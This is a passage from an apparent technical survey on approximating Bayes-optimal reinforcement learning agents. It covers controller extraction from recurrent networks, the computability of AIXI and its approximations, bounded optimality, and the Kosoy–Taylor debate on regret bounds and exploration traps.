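Many learned agents use recurrent neural networks, whose memory is a list of real numbers that the network updates after every observation. Such an agent has no finite table of rules, so researchers can't compute its value by solving the linear system. Instead, they either estimate properties of the network directly or build a finite-state controller that imitates it.

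Marzari and Marchesini (2026) take the first approach in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. For a given observation, they ask what share of the network's possible memory contents would lead to an undesired action, such as steering into an obstacle, and they prove that computing this share exactly is #P-hard. Older methods raise false alarms because they enclose the possible memory contents in a simple geometric region that also includes contents no real history produces.

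The method runs the trained agent, records its memory contents, and trains a classifier to recognise which contents can occur. It then estimates what share of these contents, by volume, lead to the undesired action, with statistical bounds on the error. The estimate covers one kind of mistake and does not measure the agent's expected reward. It may also differ from how often the agent makes the mistake in practice, because some memory contents occur much more often than others.

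*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2026, takes the second approach. Hudák and colleagues train a recurrent network in a simulator and record its observations and actions. They then fit a controller to these records. One method uses Alergia, an automata-learning algorithm that merges histories after which the network behaves similarly. The other trains a second neural network, with a fixed number of memory states, to imitate the first. A model checker then computes the controller's exact value.

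The table gives results for the second way, averaged over ten training runs. All the controllers have three memory states. The last column gives the value of a controller from SAYNT, a planner that combines a search over beliefs with a search over controllers.

| Problem | Hidden states | Network (estimated) | Extracted controller (exact) | SAYNT (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.54 | 8.59 |
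| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −48.17 | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −12.56 | −12.71 | −16.12 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The controllers lose little of the networks' value, and on the large problems they clearly outperform SAYNT. But knowing a controller's exact value doesn't show that it is near the optimum. On rocks-16, the extracted controller imitates its network closely, yet SAYNT's result proves that it is at least 11.79 below the best possible value. On the other problems there is no upper bound to compare with, so the distance to the optimum is unknown.

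The exact value also applies only to the controller, not to the network. The two agree on most of the recorded runs but may differ after histories that the records don't contain, so getting the guarantee requires deploying the controller.

Extraction is harder when the agent must handle many possible environments. Hudák and colleagues also train networks for lists of up to 12,000 POMDPs and compute each controller's value in the worst one. On one problem with 7,056 POMDPs, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. An imitating network with continuous memory matched the original, so they attribute the gap to the limit on memory states.

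Marzari and Marchesini object that extraction scales exponentially with the size of the network's memory. This applies to methods that round each number in the memory separately, since 64 numbers with three levels each give about $10^{30}$ combinations. Hudák and colleagues avoid the problem by having their imitating network choose directly among a fixed number of memory states, though this makes the imitation less exact.

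According to Hudák and colleagues, Carr and colleagues were the first to extract verified controllers for POMDPs from recurrent networks. They trained their networks on policies for the fully observed problem instead of using reinforcement learning. The idea of extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks goes back to the 1990s.

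## Approximating idealised Bayesian agents

The hardness results so far concern agents with an explicit list of hypotheses. Theorists have also defined a Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers every environment a computer could simulate. No program can act exactly as this agent would, so any program that approximates it has to limit which programs, environments or policies it considers, or how far it looks ahead.

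### AIXI

Marcus Hutter proposed this agent in 2000 and named it AIXI. It maximises expected discounted reward under the prior

$$\xi=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu,\qquad w(\nu)\propto 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for environment $\nu$ on some fixed universal computer. If one environment's shortest program is 10 bits longer than another's, it gets about a thousandth of the weight.

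The prior extends Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction to agents that act. When a computable process generates the data, the total squared error of Solomonoff's predictions over an infinite sequence is at most proportional to $K$. AIXI likewise learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but it may never learn what results other actions would have had.

The sum has to include programs that eventually stop producing observations, because no algorithm can exclude them all. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) shows that Hutter's original definition of AIXI handled these programs badly. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives almost no reward and then 0 forever. An agent following the original definition chooses the second action, because it counts only futures in which the environment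 never ends. Leike and Hutter correct this by also counting rewards that arrive before the environment ends.

### How far AIXI is from being computable

No program computes AIXI's actions, whichever universal computer defines the prior. If one did, another program could simulate an environment that gives reward 0 while the agent acts as AIXI would, and reward 1 forever once it deviates. This environment has some positive weight $w$ in the prior. AIXI would receive reward 0 at every step in this environment, and would eventually expect almost no reward from following its own policy. But its experience would always be consistent with the environment, so the environment's posterior weight would never fall below $w$, and the expected value of deviating would always be at least $w$. AIXI would therefore eventually deviate from its own policy, which is impossible.

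The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by how far they are from being computable. Its first level contains $\Sigma^0_1$, the problems whose yes-answers a program can eventually confirm, and $\Pi^0_1$, those whose no-answers a program can eventually confirm. Whether a given program halts is a $\Sigma^0_1$ problem. Problems in both classes are decidable and form $\Delta^0_1$. Each higher level is defined in the same way, but for programs that can consult an oracle for the level below. Whether a program halts on every input is a $\Pi^0_2$ problem.

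Leike and Hutter place the agents as follows. The hardness results in the table are for particular universal computers.

| Agent | Optimal policy | Policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| One that knows its computable environment | $\Delta^0_2$ | $\Delta^0_1$ |
| AIXI with the corrected definition | $\Delta^0_3$, $\Sigma^0_1$-hard | $\Delta^0_2$, $\Sigma^0_1$-hard |
| AIXI as originally defined | $\Delta^0_4$, $\Pi^0_2$-hard | $\Delta^0_3$, $\Pi^0_2$-hard |

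Exact optimality is one level harder than near-optimality in the arithmetical hierarchy because of ties. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 forever, and another does the same if all of infinitely many searches succeed but gives less otherwise. An optimal policy that always picks the second lever in a tie would pick it exactly when all the searches succeed, so computing its choice would settle a $\Pi^0_2$ question. An agent that accepts a small loss doesn't need to detect ties.

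Even a near-optimal policy can be uncomputable. Leike and Hutter construct a prior that gives a large weight to an environment with two actions. One action gives a reward of ½ forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if a given program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The right choice is better by at least 1/8, so any policy within 1/9 of the optimum must choose correctly. By varying the program, one could use such a policy to solve the halting problem.

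Problems in $\Delta^0_2$ are called limit computable, which means that a program can keep producing guesses that eventually settle on a correct answer. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, AIXI with the corrected definition has a limit-computable policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that any ideal for agents should be limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research. They also show that fixing the agent's lifetime moves AIXI as originally defined down one level in the arithmetical hierarchy, to the level of the corrected version, which does not change.

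Limit computability is a weak requirement because it sets no limit on how long the guesses take to settle, and no program can tell in general whether they have. An agent that must act at a certain time might act on a guess that would have changed a second later, and the correction is useless if the action has already led to a state the agent can't escape.

According to the 2017 abstract, AIXI is not limit computable. The paper proves this for the original definition, and for exactly optimal behaviour in one specially built environment that also allows ties. For the corrected definition it proves only $\Sigma^0_1$-hardness, which leaves open whether some exactly optimal policy is limit computable.

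Uncomputability is a different obstacle from NP- or PSPACE-hardness. Given enough time, a planner for a finite-horizon POMDP could go through every history and find the exact optimum. For a discounted POMDP, it could get within any $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, because it can calculate the probability of every history. It can't do this with AIXI's prior, because a program can only approximate those probabilities from below and cannot compute how close it is. The extra difficulty therefore comes from the prior, not from planning. Restricting the prior to a finite list of small environments removes this difficulty, but the clause example shows that NP-hardness remains.

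### Limiting the programs

Hutter also defined AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs that are at most $l$ bits long and run for at most $t$ steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn.

1. Before acting, the agent goes through all proofs up to some length and keeps the programs that provably never claim more than their expected reward under $\xi$.
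2. At every decision, it runs each of these programs for $t$ steps.
3. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim.

The claims are reliable lower bounds on expected reward, so AIXItl always follows the program in the pool with the highest claim. It doesn't need to compute $\xi$, because lower bounds are enough and one can approximate $\xi$ from below. But a program that makes no provable claim about its reward has no influence on the agent, however well it acts.

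Each AIXItl decision takes time of order $t\,2^l$, on top of an initial proof search that is exponential in the length of the proofs. Even if programs were limited to 100 bits and each ran for a microsecond, one decision would take about $4\times10^{16}$ years. AIXItl avoids the uncomputability, but it is too slow for any useful implementation.

### Limiting the environments

In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built a version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the class of all programs with prediction trees. To use a tree, the agent checks the most recent bit of its history, then perhaps the one before it, and so on, until it reaches a leaf with an estimated probability that the next bit is 1.

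There are 5 such trees of depth at most two, 677 of depth at most four, and about 210 billion of depth at most six. A method called context-tree weighting averages over all of them without listing them. For each node $s$, which stands for a particular run of recent bits, it computes

$$P_s=\tfrac12\,\hat P_s+\tfrac12\,P_{0s}P_{1s}.$$

Here $\hat P_s$ is the probability that the tree gives to the bits seen after $s$ if it stops there, and the product covers the case where it looks one bit further back. At the maximum depth $D$, $P_s$ is $\hat P_s$. A new bit affects only the $D+1$ nodes that match the recent history, so the agent can update an exact Bayesian average over billions of models in $D+1$ small steps.

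This average predicts almost as well as the best tree in the class. Over $n$ bits, its total coding loss exceeds that of the best tree with $L$ leaves by at most

$$2L-1+L\Big(\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac nL+1\Big)\ \text{bits}.$$

For four leaves and 10,000 bits, the excess is at most 34 bits. The bound applies to prediction along the history the agent actually produces, so it doesn't guarantee high reward. It also doesn't help if the environment depends on something further back than $D$ bits. If each step takes 10 bits and $D$ is 100, the agent can't see anything that happened more than ten steps ago.

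To plan, the agent simulates possible futures from the averaged model, simulating actions that have looked promising more often. With enough simulations, it converges on the best plan for that model over a fixed horizon. However, Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos showed in 2007 that if early results are misleading, the number of simulations this kind of search needs can grow faster than exponentially with depth.

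Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small problems without giving it the rules. It learned to play noughts and crosses and a three-card version of poker close to optimally. In a version of Pac-Man where it saw only its surroundings, it learned to avoid walls and seek food but did not reach optimal play. These tests show that a broad prior can work on small problems. They don't measure how close the agent comes to AIXI, because nobody can compute how much reward AIXI would get.

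### Limiting the look-ahead

Tree search can also approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour for priors without the structure of prediction trees, as long as the agent can sample environments from its posterior. Sparse sampling, the simplest method with a guarantee, tries each of $A$ actions $C$ times at every node down to depth $d$. The search tree has about $(AC)^d$ nodes, regardless of the number of states. With two actions, five samples per action and a depth of ten, that is 10 billion nodes.

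In *Learning is planning*, Asmuth and Littman (2012) apply BFS3, a more selective version of sparse sampling, to the agent's beliefs. BFS3 keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of every node. Each simulated run follows the action with the highest upper bound, then the outcome with the largest gap between its bounds, weighted by how often that outcome was sampled. With 1,000 runs per estimate, two actions, five samples per action and ten steps, a decision takes at most a million samples.

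BFS3 draws a new environment from the posterior for each simulated transition, then discards it. In posterior sampling, the agent instead acts on one draw for a while, so in the room with one door it opens the door after about 1% of its draws. With five samples per action, BFS3 would open the door only if it were good in at least three of them, which happens about once in 100,000 decisions.

Asmuth and Littman argue that, with high probability, BFS3 is close to Bayes-optimal on all but a polynomial number of steps, under two conditions:

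- the search would give accurate values if it knew the true environment;
- after a fixed number of tries of an action in a state, the posterior predicts its effects accurately.

The first condition can take a lot of computation to meet. In a combination-lock environment, which gives a reward only after the right sequence of $d$ actions, the search may need $A^d$ runs, or about a million for 20 binary actions. Asmuth and Littman call the assumption that far fewer runs are enough "theoretically dubious but practically reasonable", since rewards in many problems guide the search early on.

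Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee doesn't cover traps, for the same reason that Kolter and Ng's doesn't. Asmuth and Littman note that coming within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal value at every step remains intractable.

Arthur Guez, David Silver and Peter Dayan reduced the computation needed for such searches in 2012. Their planner draws one environment at the start of each simulated run and keeps it until the run ends. Each simulated history then has the same probability as it would if the planner updated the posterior after every step. The planner therefore still converges to Bayes-optimal behaviour, without computing a posterior inside the tree.

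### Training a network across many environments

A designer can avoid planning at decision time altogether by training a neural network with memory. In every training episode, the trainer draws a hypothesis from the prior, lets the network act in it, and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to increase reward. The average reward in training is

$$\sum_i p_i\,V_{\mu_i}(\pi_\theta),$$

which is exactly what a Bayes-optimal policy maximises. If the network could represent every policy and training found the global maximum, the result would be Bayes-optimal, although nobody had programmed it to compute a posterior.

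In practice, training searches locally, and a local optimum can be worse than the best policy even in a tiny problem. One case of the clause example has three variables and every clause except "$x$ or $y$ or $z$". Each of the three clauses with exactly two negated variables has a prior probability of 0.2, and each of the other four has 0.1. Setting every variable to false satisfies all the clauses and earns 1. Setting every variable to true earns only 0.9, but it is a local optimum because changing any single variable lowers the reward to 0.8.

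Suppose the network initially sets each variable to true with probability $p$. Its expected reward is

$$1-0.3\,p+0.2\,p^3,$$

which is lowest at $p=1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. If $p$ starts below this value, gradient ascent leads to the optimum. If it starts above, training ends at 0.9 and stays there. Restarting from several random points would solve this small case, but the hardness of the clause example means that no fast training method can succeed on every large formula, unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised algorithms.

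The training signal also affects which policy a network learns. Some designers train networks to predict the action that an informed agent would take in each environment, which is easier than learning from reward. A network that learns this perfectly chooses each action with the posterior probability that it is the right one, so it behaves like posterior sampling. In the technician's problem, an informed technician never runs the test, so a network trained this way would guess at once and earn 5, whereas a network trained well on reward would test first and earn 7.

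On simple tasks, agents trained on reward or prediction accuracy can come very close to Bayes-optimal behaviour. In 2020, Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues compared recurrent networks trained this way with known Bayes-optimal solutions to problems such as predicting coin flips and choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. The networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents, and one could approximately translate the internal states of each into those of the other. The comparison was possible only because these tasks have computable Bayes-optimal solutions.

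For harder problems, a Bayes-optimal solution is usually not available for comparison. Hudák and colleagues' 2026 networks for long lists of POMDPs are much closer in scale to useful applications, but worst-case results like theirs don't show how close a network comes to Bayes-optimal reward under a prior.

### Making the best program the ideal

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian suggested in 1995 that AIXI-like agents are the wrong ideal for real machines. They define a bounded-optimal program for a machine $M$ and a class of environments $E$ as

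$$\ell^*\in\arg\max_{\ell\in L_M} V(\ell,M,E),$$

where $L_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run and $V$ is the expected reward when it runs one of them. The environment doesn't wait while the program computes. If each minute of delay costs 1, a rule that earns 9 immediately is better than one that earns 10 after five minutes of calculation.

A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so a best one always exists. Which program is best may depend on trivial details of the machine, so Russell and Subramanian also define asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well in all sufficiently complex environments as the best program does on the original machine.

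The looser standard makes some programs easy to construct. Suppose an agent must act at an unknown deadline, but its planning method needs a time budget set in advance. The agent can run the method with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and act on the last plan it finished. When the deadline comes, that plan's budget is more than a quarter of the elapsed time. An agent on a machine four times as fast therefore does as well as one that knew the deadline in advance, provided that longer budgets never give worse plans.

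One objection to bounded optimality is that finding the best program can be as hard as the planning it replaces. For one fixed clause formula with 100 variables, a bounded-optimal program only has to print 100 stored values, which almost any machine can do, but working out which values to store is NP-hard.

Defenders can reply that a designer, or a selection process such as evolution, has to do this search only once. If the search takes $10^{12}$ steps and saves $10^9$ steps in every later episode, the total saved matches the steps spent after 1,000 episodes. This is a good reply when the agent will face the same kind of problem many times and the designer has enough computing power for the search.

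It is much weaker when the agent receives a new formula in every episode. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if a program of polynomial size could solve every formula of a given length in polynomial time, then the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes built on NP, would collapse to its second level. Most researchers think the hierarchy does not collapse. If they are right, no small, fast program can solve all these formulas, however much effort goes into designing it. A bounded-optimal program would still exist, but it would have to fail on some of them.

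Selection processes have limited computing power too. Evolution and gradient training make local improvements, so they can stop at a program that is far from the best, and a designer usually has no short proof that this has happened. The definition is therefore a fairer standard for judging agents than AIXI, but it doesn't provide a way to meet that standard.

In 2012, Joseph Halpern, Rafael Pass and Lior Seeman studied a case where a very simple program does well. An agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The risky action yields a gain when the world is in a good state and a loss when it is in a bad one, and the world occasionally switches between the two. The agent learns about the state only when it takes the risky action.

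One model represents the agent as a finite automaton that moves up or down its memory states as good or bad signals arrive, and sometimes tries the risky action again after a period of choosing the safe one. As the world changes less often and the automaton gets more memory states, its average reward approaches that of an agent who always knows the state of the world. Its behaviour also qualitatively matches what people do in experiments, including some behaviour that would look irrational in an agent with unlimited memory.

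The result depends on mistakes being reversible. When a risk turns out badly, the automaton loses only a little reward and can return to the safe action at the next step. If the environment contained a trap, these occasional experiments would eventually ruin the agent.

### Should an agent learn every environment?

AIXI maximises average reward under its prior, but it can do badly in a particular environment forever. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step and could earn 0.6 by lifting its left arm. If it assigns a probability of more than 1/6 to the hypothesis that lifting the arm would lead to a reward of 0 forever, the Bayes-optimal policy never lifts it, so the agent never learns that doing so would earn more. Vanessa Kosoy calls this Bayesian paranoia.

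One might instead require an agent to eventually become optimal in every environment it considers possible. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) studies two versions of this requirement for deterministic computable environments. In the strong version, the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value must go to zero. In the weak version, only the average of this gap over time must go to zero, so the agent can still explore on rare occasions.

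No agent satisfies the strong version for any computable discount function. Suppose one environment always gives a reward of ½ for going up and 0 for going down. A second environment is identical until the agent has gone down for a long enough stretch, after which going down gives a reward of 1. An agent that becomes optimal in the first environment must eventually stop going down for such long stretches, so it can miss the reward in the second.

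Some policies achieve the weak version under ordinary geometric discounting, but no computable deterministic policy does. For any such policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 exactly when the agent takes a different action from the one the policy chooses. Under a discount function that makes the agent's horizon grow in proportion to its age, even uncomputable policies fail, because the necessary exploration takes up too much of the agent's lifetime. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI itself fails the weak version because it eventually stops exploring. Leike and Hutter describe a limit-computable agent that achieves the weak version by adding bursts of exploration.

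An asymptotically optimal agent can still do badly. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent already stuck in a trap counts as optimal, as it did in the convergence result for posterior sampling. In 2020, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every stochastically computable environment will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

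The door example shows why. If opening the door is the only way to check it, an agent guaranteed to find the permanent reward behind a good door must eventually open the door. If the door is bad, the same policy is certain to end in disaster. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent that learns from a mentor and explores more when it expects to gain more information. It is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance, but it outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents in a simple environment with traps and a weak mentor.

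### Kosoy and Taylor on the right ideal

Kosoy wants a theory of intelligence that includes regret bounds, which guarantee that an agent does nearly as well as one that knew the true environment. These bounds are central to a research programme that Kosoy set out in 2018 and restated in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). In an online discussion of these ideas, the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor argued for an agent more like AIXI, which maximises expected utility under a fixed prior.

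Their disagreement is clearest in an example with two buttons. One leads to heaven and the other to hell, the agent can't find out which is which, and pressing neither within a minute also leads to hell. If both arrangements are equally likely, every policy that presses a button succeeds half the time, and the Bayesian regret is ½. No agent can have low regret in both environments. Kosoy therefore asked what assumption would rule out one or both of them, while Taylor saw no reason to rule out either and thought one should give up the regret bound instead.

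A Bayes-optimal policy still exists here, and if one arrangement is more likely, the policy favours the right button. This supports Taylor's view that the prior should guide decisions an agent can make only once. Taylor also objected to how low-regret methods explore. If an agent gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that starting a nuclear war is good, posterior sampling has a 5% chance of starting one in each learning period. After 14 periods, the chance that it has started one is more than half.

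Kosoy replied that the agent would probably discard the dangerous hypothesis first, because the agent's cautious initial policy would lose value faster if that hypothesis were true. This argument holds only if acting cautiously produces evidence, which it doesn't in the room with one door.

Kosoy's main argument for regret bounds is that they would explain why intelligence works at all. People evolved in one environment and later succeeded in very different ones. A guarantee that covers many environments would explain this, whereas an agent can do well on average over a prior and still fail completely in the actual world. Taylor replied that evolution tries many priors and keeps those that work, so an agent's success in its own environment is no coincidence. But Taylor agreed that something still has to explain why any simple prior does well in our universe, and that Bayesianism alone doesn't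 explain it for agents with limited computing power.

Kosoy suggested that the world's dangers might come in layers. A weak learner, such as evolution, rarely falls into traps, and what it learns lets a stronger learner explore the next layer safely. Taylor doubted that this describes our world, because people avoid nuclear war by reasoning about it in advance, and limiting the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer took scientific and political knowledge that no individual could have discovered alone. Kosoy agreed that people shouldn't start wars to test theories, but thought the example showed that they had learned enough beforehand. Kosoy and Taylor agreed more closely on physical reasons why many actions are safe, such as the fact that the effects of a local action usually stay local and fade.

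### A tractable approximation to Bayes-optimality

Kosoy later described approximate Bayes-optimality as the only obvious natural requirement for an agent that faces traps, and called finding tractable approximations the central question. This position agrees with much of Taylor's case. But exact Bayes-optimality isn't even weakly feasible, so Kosoy proposed conditions that a good approximation should meet.

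One condition is that a fast algorithm should guarantee a level of reward, relative to the Bayes-optimal policy, that is close to the best any fast algorithm could guarantee. In the clause example, coin flips already meet this condition, because they guarantee 7/8 and no fast algorithm can guarantee noticeably more unless P = NP.

However, an algorithm can meet this condition even if its guarantee is almost worthless. In the version with 35 rounds, coin flips earn $(7/8)^{35}$, or about 0.9% of the highest possible reward, and no fast algorithm can guarantee as much as 1%, so the two limits are close together only because both are close to zero.

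Kosoy also asks that the algorithm become asymptotically Bayes-optimal, with close to the best possible regret, when the prior has no traps, and that it lose only a little when the traps are small. This condition excludes an agent that always flips coins. Posterior sampling meets the requirement for priors without traps, but it doesn't account for how dangerous a trap is. Kosoy did not present an algorithm that meets these conditions. The expanding safety envelope is an attempt at one, but it works only on some priors.

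An agent might also start from a policy known to be fairly safe. Kosoy's examples are the knowledge people learn from others and the instincts a species inherits. For an AI system, the starting policy could come from imitating people, or from quantilization, which means choosing at random among the best-looking actions that a trusted policy might take. This reduces the number of traps the agent meets while learning, but the guarantee is then only as good as the starting policy.

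In this approach, regret would still be useful for measuring how much experience an agent needs. To use it this way, Kosoy suggests choosing how to divide the prior into hypotheses, since the regret depends on the division but the Bayes-optimal policy doesn't. If a division separates only what the agent can safely learn, its regret may go to zero even if that of a finer division does not. In the two-button problem, treating both arrangements as a single random environment reduces the regret from ½ to 0 but leaves the agent nothing to learn. A useful division therefore has to separate as many hypotheses as the agent can distinguish without risking a trap.
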